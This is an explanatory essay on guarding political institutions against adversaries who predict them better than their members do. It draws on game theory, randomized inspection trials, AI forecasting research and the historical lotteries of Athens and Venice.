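# Designing political institutions to resist adversaries who model them better than their members do

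## Adversaries who predict an institution better than its members do

A political institution is a set of rules together with the people who apply them. A legislature, court, regulator or electorate takes an input, such as a bill, lawsuit, application or campaign, and follows a procedure to reach a decision. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), treat this process as a loop in which citizens and groups send in demands, officials sort and decide them, and the published results guide what people try next. Much of an institution's value comes from its regularity, since people can plan around a court that treats like cases alike. But that regularity also lets an outsider predict how the institution will respond to a given input, and an outsider who predicts well can choose the input that produces the decision he wants.

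Capture, in the broad sense, means that an adversary gets the decision it wants from an institution, by bribery, persuasion, pressure or use of the rules. A *superior modeller* is an adversary that predicts the institution's behaviour better than its members can. It may be a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Small cases have long existed. For example, a lobbyist with thirty years' experience may well predict a committee's votes more accurately than its newest member does.

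Suppose an inspectorate visits a chemical plant on the first Monday of every quarter. The plant's filter costs 1,000 euros a day to run, or 365,000 euros a year. A manager who knows the timetable can run it only on the four inspection days, pay 4,000 euros a year, and pass every inspection without bribing anyone. The inspectorate may even conclude from the clean record that this plant needs fewer visits.

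Suppose the inspectorate catches on, scraps the timetable and tells its staff to visit whenever they see fit. The inspectors now believe their visits are irregular, but they avoid Fridays, group nearby plants to save on travel, and rush to fill their quota before the budget year ends. A manager with a few years of visit records and some statistics can recover most of this pattern, which the inspectors don't know they follow.

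Adversaries can exploit officials' reading habits as easily as their travel habits. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a public consultation in which an agency checks every contributor's identity, so nobody can submit under a false name. Officials still tend to take fluency, careful argument and volume as signs of how much the public cares. Once anyone can have a machine write a polished submission, those signs no longer track effort or knowledge, and the agency misreads the submissions even though every one is admissible. The security writer Bruce Schneier would call deliberately exploiting this weakness a hack of the rule system.

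### Hume's knave

The standard advice on designing institutions against bad behaviour was already a maxim among political writers when David Hume discussed it in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). The maxim is that anyone planning a constitution should suppose every man a knave who seeks only his private interest, and arrange the offices so that this interest makes him serve the public. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the line from Hume. Hume did not think that most people were knaves, and he found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. His explanation was that people behave worse for a party than for themselves, because their own side will always applaud them. An assembly also decides by majority, so once self-interest moves most of its members, the honest ones cannot change the outcome.

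Designers who follow the maxim assume the worst about officeholders' motives but assume that their intelligence is fairly ordinary. For each office, they work out where the holder's interest leads and adjust the powers until selfish conduct benefits the public. This method covers only the moves the designers thought of, so they set no incentives for a further move that a knave might see.

Hume came close to stating that second assumption himself. He wrote that checks work more regularly in republics because the members of large assemblies may be presumed "nearly equal in capacity and virtue", so only their numbers, riches and authority need to be considered. A king or chief minister is a single person, who may be brilliant or dull, so no fixed allotment of power suits every holder, and power that is too great for one may be too little for another. A superior modeller is a far more extreme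 version of Hume's able minister, and it may sit outside the constitution altogether, in which case it has no constitutional powers to adjust.

His account of the British balance raises another difficulty. He thought the House of Commons could have absorbed the other powers, but held back because the Crown had enough offices to give out that members' individual interests restrained the interest of the House as a whole. Anyone who can offer members something can influence them in the same way, and this works best for whoever knows most exactly what each member wants.

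Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. This oversight stops working if the agent understands the legislature far better than the legislature understands the agent. Rost considers an AI system to which a polity has given authority, rather than an outsider trying to capture a polity. He makes a conceptual argument and does not specify how large a gap would break the assumption.

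### Assuming that the adversary knows everything

Cryptographers have long assumed the worst about an adversary's knowledge as well as its motives. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Engineers now use *Kerckhoffs's principle* to mean that a system should stay safe when the adversary knows everything about it except a short secret, the key. The principle is practical because methods leak and are slow and expensive to replace, whereas a clerk can change a key in a moment.

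Kerckhoffs's principle suits public institutions rather well, because so much about them is already open. Anyone can study statutes, voting records and past judgments, and a judge cannot change her temperament once an adversary has worked it out. A designer who follows the principle assumes the adversary has all of this information, and an excellent model of every official, then asks what short secret remains. For an inspectorate, it might be the random draw of plants to visit the next morning.

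The cipher known as the one-time pad shows how much protection a random secret can give. The sender writes the message as a string of $n$ ones and zeros, tosses a fair coin $n$ times to make a key of the same length, and adds the key to the message digit by digit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The receiver has a copy of the key and reverses the sum. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext $c$. For any message $m$ of length $n$, exactly one key turns $m$ into $c$, and the coin was as likely to produce that key as any other. So $P(c \mid m) = 2^{-n}$ for every message, and by Bayes' rule $P(m \mid c) = P(m)$. If she gave "attack at dawn" a 30% chance before the interception, she should still give it 30% afterwards. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949, and it holds however clever the eavesdropper is and however fast her computers are.

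An ordinary cipher uses a short key over and over. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, far too many to try one by one. Yet unless the message is very short, usually only one key yields readable text, so the ciphertext contains enough information for an eavesdropper with enough computing power to recover the message. A mathematical shortcut or a new kind of machine could make that recovery practical. The cipher therefore protects its users only while the adversary lacks time, data or insight.

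An *intelligence-independent guarantee* is a limit on what an adversary can gain that does not loosen as the adversary gets cleverer, provided stated assumptions hold. The one-time pad has such a guarantee if the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. If a clerk uses one pad for two messages, adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the messages, which a patient reader can separate. A clever adversary will therefore target the clerk rather than the cipher. The pad also hides only the content of a message, so an adversary can still learn that somebody sent one.

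Any proposed defence of a political institution can be judged by what its guarantee assumes and whether that guarantee weakens as the adversary grows more intelligent. A defence that holds up against more intelligent adversaries in theory can still fail in practice if it relies on assumptions that no real parliament or agency could satisfy.

### How well AI systems predict people and politics

AI systems became much better forecasters between 2025 and 2026. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. Entrants estimate the probability of public events, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars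 building the winning bot. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only the next four months.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, ran a harder test in the first months of 2026 that pitted ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on 99 questions. A score of zero would mean equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result does not show that either team was more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Compared individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

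The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and concedes that extrapolating from them gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast* (2026), objects that those humans worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that testers had shown it. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts. But its objection that a model may be copying the market is serious here, because a system that repeats market odds provides nothing that a committee's own staff could not look up.

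A bigger gap between these contests and exploitation is that tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, while an exploiter needs to know what the committee will do *if* he tables this amendment on that day. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but still placed AI below the top superforecasters. No one has yet studied how accurate properly causal forecasts are. The institute's researchers are approaching the problem through Freeciv, a strategy game they can reload from a saved position with exactly one thing changed.

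We also don't know how far forecasting can improve beyond the human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks much of the remaining uncertainty may be irreducible chance. The essay points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain, so predictability is partly something people design.

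Predicting particular people is a separate skill, with a weaker record. Researchers build "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a given individual would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites results for twins built from interviews. Their accuracy is divided by how consistently the same people answered two weeks apart, so a score of 1.0 means the twin reproduces a person's answers as well as that person does two weeks later. On a large American attitude survey, the twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey data added, compared with 0.74 from demographic facts alone. On economic games, which come closest to strategic behaviour, they scored 0.66.

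A model can score well on average without predicting individuals well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models kept their error low by staying near what a typical person would answer, though GPT-4, now an old system, was a partial exception. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that matching overall survey results does not show that a model reproduces individual answers or subgroup patterns. Such a model may be good enough to predict an electorate but much less useful for predicting the swing vote on a panel of five.

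Twins also tend to answer more rationally than the people they model. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers correlated at 0.46 with their human counterparts' answers, and on one question 99.8% of twins gave the textbook answer, compared with 71.5% of people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same bias towards *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. An adversary who relied on such twins would miss the lapses of judgment most worth exploiting.

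Courts are easier to predict, because a few judges leave a long written record. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of material from the United States Supreme Court that correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases in the term that began in October 2024. The Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reversed" already does fairly well. According to the Civitas Institute, the human crowd at FantasySCOTUS, a prediction game, predicted 94.74% of cases correctly in the following term. Because the two figures cover different terms, they don't show whether the model or the crowd predicts better. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four leading language models on every argued case of that later term and concluded that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

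Advocates are using such tools regardless. Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* reports that Neal Katyal, a lawyer in the Court's tariffs case, claimed an AI model had predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". This is his own account of his preparation. When Justice Sonia Sotomayor heard about a system that predicts the Court's decisions, she thought it was "a very bad thing".

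Forecasters have also begun to make predictions about whole political systems. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) tracks how political scientists rate American democracy on a scale of 0 to 100. The July rating was 60. Human forecasters expected it to be 51 by the end of the year, and two AI forecasting firms each predicted 56. Which forecast was closer won't be known until the year-end survey. One of those firms, Mantic, already supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

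Nobody has shown that any AI system can model a whole political system better than its members do. The contests described above do not test the most important claim, that machines can predict an institution better than insiders can, because they compare machines only with outside forecasters. A justice knows how she intends to vote and can ask her colleagues about their votes. To exploit a prediction, someone must also act on it through money, timing or persuasion. AI systems have done well at persuasion in recent experiments.

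An exploiter rarely needs to predict the whole system. Predicting one committee, one inspectorate's travel habits or one wavering judge may be enough, and forecasts have become much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI firm FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An adversary who can afford thousands of attempts does not need to be right very often.

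### The proposed answers

Advocates of random inspection, and of choosing decision-makers by lot, would replace predictable choices with random ones. The constitutional tradition of Hume and Hamilton divides power, so that an adversary has to win over several bodies to get its way. Circuit breakers halt or slow a process when a set trigger is met, so that speed stops being an advantage. Some agencies, including tax offices, keep their selection criteria secret, against Kerckhoffs's advice, in the hope that people can't game criteria they can't see. Mechanism designers, economists who write rules for strategic participants, try to ensure that a false report gains nothing, however well the liar predicts everyone else. Sceptics doubt all of these approaches because they expect a clever enough reader to find a loophole in any written rule. Others would give the defenders AI systems of their own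 to try to close the gap in prediction.

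## Random inspection

Under random inspection, the manager of the chemical plant would have no timetable or habit to learn. Each morning someone draws a number to decide whether an inspector goes out that day. However well the manager understands the inspectorate, he can't exploit the decision in advance because nobody has made it yet.

A manager can exploit random inspections if their number is fixed in advance. Suppose the inspectorate can still make only about four visits a year to this plant. If it draws four dates at random in January, the manager can safely leave the filter off after the fourth visit. If it instead draws every morning, with a 4 in 365 chance of a visit, he can't use past visits to predict the next one. Leaving the filter off for a day then saves him 1,000 euros and costs him, on average, 4/365 of the fine. With any fine above 91,250 euros, running the filter is cheaper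 every day, even for a manager with a perfect model of every inspector.

### The minimax theorem

The general result behind this is the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers two-player games with finitely many moves that are *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains what the other loses.

Take an inspector who can visit one of two sites, and an adversary who will breach the rules at one of them. A breach that the inspector misses costs the public 3 at site A and 1 at site B, and a breach that she catches costs nothing. If she always visits A, the adversary goes to B and gains 1. If she always visits B, it goes to A and gains 3. Now let her visit A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A breach at A gains $(1-p)\cdot 3$ on average and a breach at B gains $p \cdot 1$. The adversary will pick whichever is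 larger, so she does best to make them equal:

$$(1-p)\cdot 3 = p \cdot 1, \qquad p = 0.75.$$

Both sites now yield 0.75, so the adversary can't gain by choosing one over the other, even if it knows that figure and has read every report the inspector ever wrote.

The adversary can do a similar calculation. If it breaches A a quarter of the time and B the rest of the time, it gains 0.75 on average wherever the inspector goes. So the inspector can limit the adversary's average gain to 0.75, the adversary can guarantee itself that average, and neither can do better against a competent opponent.

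Von Neumann showed that every game of this kind has such a number. Write $x$ for the inspector's probabilities, $y$ for the adversary's, and $L$ for the table of losses. Then

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{y}\; x^{\top} L\, y \;=\; \max_{y}\,\min_{x}\; x^{\top} L\, y .$$

On the left, the inspector fixes her probabilities first and the adversary replies knowing them. On the right, the adversary goes first. Without randomness, the order matters a lot. The inspector loses 1 if she must name her site first, while the adversary gains 0 if it must name its site first. When both can randomize, both values are 0.75, so going second gives no advantage.

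In a zero-sum game, the inspector loses nothing by announcing the probabilities. She worked out 0.75 by assuming that the adversary would know it and make the best reply, so publishing it only makes her assumption true. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives the general rule that in any two-player zero-sum game, a player neither gains nor loses by committing in advance to the optimal mixed strategy.

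The figure is an average, however. Site A goes uninspected on a quarter of days, and if a breach happens there on one of those days, the loss is the full 3. The average can also be high. With one inspector and a hundred sites, each worth 1, the best mixture visits each site with probability 0.01, which leaves an expected loss of 0.99. A guarantee that holds regardless of the adversary's intelligence can therefore still be poor, and only more inspectors will improve it.

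### When interests are not exactly opposed

In practice, agencies and the firms they police seldom want exactly opposite things. An agency would most like every firm to comply without needing to be inspected. In such cases, an agency can benefit from announcing the odds of inspection in advance. This idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm gains by committing to its output before its rival chooses.

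*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows how with a small game. The moves are labeled only with letters, but the payoffs fit an inspection. The first number in each cell is the agency's payoff and the second is the firm's.

| | Firm cuts corners | Firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency stays home | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Agency visits | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A visit lowers the agency's payoff by 1 whatever the firm does, so an agency that decides each morning will never visit. The firm can work this out and cuts corners, which leaves the agency with a payoff of 1. If the agency instead commits to visiting half the time, the firm expects 0.5 whether it complies or cuts corners, and slightly more frequent visits make it comply. The agency then averages almost 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in games of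 this type, a player who can commit first does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

Random inspection works only if the agency is bound to carry out the inspections it has promised. When the firm is already complying, the agency can save itself trouble by skipping a visit. If it starts doing so, a firm that models the agency well will notice long before the agency's own board does, and will go back to cutting corners.

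Stackelberg commitment also requires more knowledge than minimax does. To find its best commitment, the agency must know what the firm wants, whereas the firm needs to know only the announced probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues describe three targets that are equally attractive to an attacker, though the defender values catching him more at some than at others. Covering each target with probability 1/3 minimizes the attacker's gain, but the mixture with the best worst case for the defender is 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Calculating this second mixture requires only the defender's own payoffs, so its guarantee holds even if nobody understands the attacker's aims. An institution facing a superior modeller with unknown purposes is probably better off with this second mixture, even though it could do better by guessing the attacker's aims correctly.

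### Tuning the odds to human error

An inspector who uses the minimax strategy gains nothing when the opponent is foolish. At an inspection probability of 0.75, a violator can expect the same gain from either site, so choosing carelessly works as well as choosing shrewdly. This looks wasteful if the likely offenders are people with known weaknesses.

Suppose the records show that human offenders, drawn by the bigger prize, go to site A 60% of the time, whatever the inspector does. Her average loss is then $0.6 \cdot 3(1-p) + 0.4 \cdot p$, or $1.8 - 1.4p$. Raising $p$ from 0.75 to 0.9 cuts her average loss from 0.75 to 0.54. But an adversary who reasons better will see that site B is now uninspected 90% of the time and go there for an average gain of 0.9. Any move away from $p = 0.75$ makes one of the sites worth more than 0.75 to an adversary who notices.

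In this example, tuning still leaves the inspector better off on average as long as fewer than about 58% of breaches come from the better reasoner. Korzhyk and colleagues also cite several models of imperfect attackers, and note that the resulting strategies work better when the defender has misjudged what the attacker wants. But tuning requires the inspector to know the share of good reasoners and be confident that it won't change. One supplier selling the same forecasts to every plant in the country could change it within a week.

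### Airports and air marshals

Security agencies have used this theory to plan real patrols, and Korzhyk and colleagues describe two major deployments. ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport, helped police decide which approach roads got checkpoints and which terminals got dog teams. IRIS helped the US Federal Air Marshals Service place armed marshals on commercial flights, a harder problem because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. When Korzhyk and colleagues wrote, the Transportation Security Administration was testing a third program, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports, and developers were working on another for the US Coast Guard's port patrols.

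Each program assigns four numbers to every target: what the defender and the attacker each get if the target is attacked while covered, and what each gets if it is attacked while uncovered. The software then looks for the best mixture of patrols for the defender to commit to, assuming the attacker has watched long enough to learn the probability of each patrol.

Not every attacker watches the patrols first, and the best strategy against one who doesn't can differ from the best strategy against one who does. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the random schedule that works best against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who sees nothing, provided that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set. The Los Angeles checkpoints meet this condition, so the police there don't need to know whether anyone is watching. The result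 fails fairly often when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

None of this measures whether the patrols stop attacks. The experiments in that paper count how often two mathematical solutions coincide. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that its patrols work, and a would-be attacker who gives up leaves no record. The numbers used to represent what an attacker wants are also hard to check. An agency's decision to adopt the software shows that its staff found it usable and credible, which is weaker evidence than a fall in attacks would be. Measuring such a fall requires studying offences that happen often enough to count.

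### Trials on people who learn

Drunk driving is one such offence. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston report a trial they ran with Nina Singh of the Rajasthan Police. A pilot in 2010 covered 40 police stations in the Indian state, and the main round in 2011 covered 183, serving about 30 million people. The researchers assigned 123 of the 183 to the programme, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Each station chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint on the best road, where possible on the same evening each week. Others moved their checkpoints among the three roads at random. The number of checkpoint nights also varied, from one to three a week.

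Night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% at stations with checkpoints, compared with stations that had none. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the rotating checkpoints, but the body gives them for rotating and fixed checkpoints combined. Accidents fell by 29% and deaths by 30% where the checkpoints rotated, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the effects of the two kinds is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Daytime accidents rose in the rotating areas, possibly because some committed drinkers started earlier.

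The arrests suggest why the fixed checkpoints failed. These checkpoints stood on the best road, so they should have caught more people than the rotating ones, and with one check a week they did for the first two weeks. After six weeks, the more often police checked a fixed site, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. Rotating sites showed no such decline. Drivers had evidently learned to avoid the fixed sites by taking another road, but when the checkpoints rotated, no road was reliably safe for them.

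Duflo and colleagues also fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other policies. Announcing the campaign beforehand raised the predicted fall in drunk driving from 36% to 46%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about how the police operate, an announced campaign of more than a month almost eliminated drunk driving in the simulation, provided every road had some chance of a checkpoint. This is Stackelberg's point again, since the police want sober drivers more than they want arrests. But these are simulations, and the model has a visible flaw. When the researchers repeated one of their main accident comparisons on simulated data, fixed checkpoints did about as well as rotating ones.

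The second trial took place in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service on 106 circuits, groups of vendors who travel together between street markets. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a predictable schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake at the stalls.

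Relative to untreated markets, the predictable schedule cut the share of stalls selling hake by 6.0 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The random schedule cut it by 19.2 points. If the two schedules worked equally well, a gap between them at least this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time ($p = 0.036$).

The mystery shoppers also found vendors using tricks that neither schedule was designed to handle. Some kept hake out of sight and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors tended to let frozen fish pass. Stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" fish. After a fourth inspection, virtually every vendor still selling hake was using one of these tricks. Twice-weekly visits reduced sales by 7.0 points, compared with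 16.2 for weekly visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned more about what inspectors overlook when visits were more frequent, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Random scheduling doesn't prevent tricks like these. A vendor who knows that the inspector won't look in the cooler doesn't need to predict when she will come.

The largest case is in Brazil, where from 2003 to 2015 the federal comptroller picked municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In their 2016 working paper of the same title, they attributed most of the fall in corruption to politicians' greater fear of consequences other than losing votes. Varella (2020), in *Do audits help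 fight corruption in Brazil?*, puts the sample at 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. The 8% and 20% figures measure the effect of having been audited and don't compare random audits with audits on a known timetable, so they add little to the case for unpredictability itself. The lottery did allow a fair comparison between municipalities, which makes the 8% figure more believable.

### From fish vendors to superior modellers

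Fixed schedules should also fail against a more intelligent adversary. Drunk drivers can learn a police routine within weeks, and a better modeller presumably needs less time. The success of the random schedules is harder to extrapolate, for reasons evident in the trials.

Some of the deterrence in Rajasthan depended on drivers' mistakes. On a final night of checks, police in every area moved to the second-best road. Even where they had previously checked only the best road, they caught far fewer drunk drivers than in untreated areas. People who had met the police on one road had wrongly concluded that the other was dangerous too, whereas an adversary with a better model of the police would have kept using the second road.

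Drivers also seem to have learned mostly from their own encounters. Duflo and colleagues tested a version of their model in which everyone instantly knew about every checkpoint, as users of a traffic app might, and it fitted the nightly arrests much worse. A better modeller could pool reports from every road in the state. But if the police chose checkpoints by an honest random draw, it would learn only the probabilities, which the police could have published anyway.

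But the police carried out only about 63% of the scheduled checkpoints, and stations with three a week skipped more of them than the others. The schedule was random, but officers decided whether to turn out on, say, a wet evening, and anyone who can predict that decision knows which nights are safe. Chile had a similar gap because the fisheries service chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for logistical convenience. A human vendor may never spot such a pattern, but an adversary who models the institution better than its members do would look for it first.

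### What the guarantee assumes

The two-site inspector's strategy depended on knowing how large a loss a breach at each site would cause. Suppose a breach at A actually causes a loss of 6, but she still believes the loss is 3. She visits A with probability 0.75, the adversary attacks A every time, and the average loss is 1.5. With the right figure, she would have visited A six times in seven and lost about 0.86 on average. Tax authorities and factory inspectors can estimate such losses reasonably well. It is much less clear how a parliament should value one captured committee vote, and an adversary who understands the consequences better than the parliament does will target whatever the parliament has undervalued.

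She also assumed that her list of the adversary's options was complete. If the adversary can breach both sites on the same day, her mixture of 0.75 concedes 1.5, and she would do better to visit A every day and concede 1. If there is a third site she does not know about, she visits it with probability zero, and no choice of $p$ helps her. The Chilean vendors found such a site, the cooler behind the price board, though they were ordinary traders with a few weeks' practice.

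Finally, the draw must be unpredictable to everyone, and the inspectors must inspect whatever it selects. The guarantee fails if the adversary learns the result before it acts.

When all of these assumptions hold, random inspection guarantees the same limit of 0.75 however clever the adversary becomes, because cleverness doesn't help in guessing an honest draw. The assumptions about stakes and options are less secure, because a more intelligent adversary is better at noticing that the inspectorate has misjudged the stakes or left a move off its list. In practice, random inspection is therefore safest where the offence is simple and there are few ways to commit it.

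## Choosing decision-makers by lot

Random inspection prevents an adversary from predicting where inspectors will go tomorrow, even if the adversary knows every inspector personally. Sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot, applies the same idea to the officials themselves. An adversary can spend years studying the finances and past decisions of a permanent board's members. If a draw next month will pick the board from the whole adult population, the adversary doesn't yet know whom to study.

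The political theorist Oliver Dowlen calls the draw a "blind break", a point in the procedure where nobody's reasons, good or bad, can affect the outcome. Peter Stone argues that a lottery sanitizes a choice by shutting out bad reasons, such as bribes and family ties. Because a lottery also shuts out good reasons, both men value it for choosing among equally acceptable options, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition*.

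Advocates differ over how much power to give people chosen by lot. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with randomly selected single-issue bodies, partly because he thinks powerful interests capture elected politicians too easily. The political theorist Samuel Bagg would give randomly chosen citizens the narrower job of overseeing officials. Critics of both proposals object that people chosen by lot never have to face voters.

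### How Athens came to draw jurors on the day

Athens kept changing its lottery for jurors as people found ways to cheat it. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* (Carawan 2015) reconstructs the changes, partly from jokes in comedies. The jurors in Aristophanes' *Wasps*, from the 420s BC, are old war comrades from neighbouring districts, and the city evidently assigned such groups to one court for long periods. Anyone with a case coming up there could find out which jurors would judge it and try to bribe them.

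By about 390 BC, Athens was assigning jurors to courts by lottery to make them harder to bribe. Eligible jurors received a section letter in their local centre, and when they reached the agora, the main square, officials matched letters to courts at random. Some jurors got round this by acquiring several identity tags with different letters, which improved their chances of sitting in a case where someone was offering bribes. So the city moved its allotment machines from the local centres to the agora, where each man could be drawn only with his own section. By about 330 BC, the procedure had grown to three or four stages.

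Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes this late version. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket bearing his name, his father's name, his district and the letter assigned to him. He drew a counter from a vase, showed it to the presiding magistrate, and went to the court whose letter was on the counter, so that nobody could pack a court with jurors of his choice. An attendant then handed him a staff in that court's colour, so that he would be noticed if he entered a different one.

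These reforms gave a briber less and less time between learning who the jurors were and hearing the verdict. They are good evidence that Athenians worried about bribery, but nobody can measure how far bribery fell. Ancient societies of all kinds also used the lot for other reasons, often religious ones, as Demont notes in *La Vie des idées* (2010). Archaeology does not settle the details either, because most of the allotment machines found in Athens date from the later Hellenistic period, as Papazarkadas observes in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*.

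### The election of the Doge

From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, by alternating lotteries and votes. The electorate was the Great Council, an assembly of about 480 oligarchs in 1268, and only those aged 30 or over took part.

| Round | What happened | Approvals each nominee needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot drew 30 members of the Great Council | |
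| 2 | A lot reduced the 30 to 9 | |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | A lot reduced the 40 to 12 | |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | A lot reduced the 25 to 9 | |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | A lot reduced the 45 to 11 | |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the Doge | 25 of 41 |

In the election of the Doge of Venice, no family could have two members in the same electoral college. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, studied the procedure as a possible model for networks in which some of the computers may be corrupt. They asked what share of the electorate an attacker must control to have a given chance of installing his candidate. Their model has two factions, and a bribed voter supports the attacker's side in every round.

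The outcome then depends mostly on the nine men left after round 2. If the attacker's faction has at least seven of them, it can fill the next college with its own people and is sure to win. If it has two or fewer, the other side has at least seven and does the same. If it has three to six, neither side can approve anyone alone, so they have to bargain. Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the two sides then fill the next college in proportion to their strength.

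Let $a_i$ be the faction's chance of getting its Doge when it has $i$ of the nine. Calculating through the later rounds gives $a_3 \approx 0.1955$, $a_4 \approx 0.3929$, $a_5 \approx 0.6071$ and $a_6 \approx 0.8045$, with 0 for anything lower and 1 for anything higher. If the attacker controls a share $q$ of a large electorate, his chance of winning is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i \binom{9}{i} q^i (1-q)^{9-i}.$$

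A faction with 30% of the electorate gets two seats or fewer 46% of the time, three to six seats 53% of the time, and seven or more 0.4% of the time. Weighting each case by $a_i$ gives an overall chance of about 18.5%. The table compares the Venetian procedure with a simple majority vote and with a single random ballot, in which every voter writes a candidate's name on a slip and one slip drawn from the urn decides the winner.

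| Attacker's share of electorate | Simple majority | Venetian procedure | Single random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 51% | 100% | 51.7% | 51% |
| 70% | 100% | 81.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

Under simple majority rule, raising an attacker's share of the votes from 49% to 51% turns certain defeat into certain victory, so the last few bribes are extremely valuable. Requiring a supermajority doesn't remove such jumps. In the model in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari 2018), a faction's chance of winning under a four-fifths rule jumps from 0 to 20% once it holds a fifth of the votes, because the larger side then has to bargain with it. Under the Venetian procedure, a few extra bribes shifted the odds only slightly, and an attacker had to control about 77% of the electorate to have a 90% chance of winning.

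The drawback is that smaller conspiracies can sometimes win. A faction with 30% of the electorate wins nearly one election in five, whereas it would always lose under simple majority. The lot therefore helps only against adversaries who can plausibly reach half the electorate, and if there are none, simple majority is safer.

Mowbray and Gollmann also gave each simulated oligarch a random list of ten preferred candidates and ran the election 10,000 times without changing the lists, so that only the lots differed. They did this with three different sets of lists, and each time the most frequent winner won only 2,000 to 2,500 of the runs. Even an adversary who knew every oligarch's preferences would therefore have guessed the winner wrong at least three times in four.

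Venice could have elected its doge in fewer rounds with almost the same protection against factions. Mowbray and Gollmann's simplified version of the procedure has seven rounds instead of ten, and it changes a faction's chance of winning by less than 0.001. They suspect that the complexity was partly ceremonial, meant to show everyone that the oligarchs took the choice seriously.

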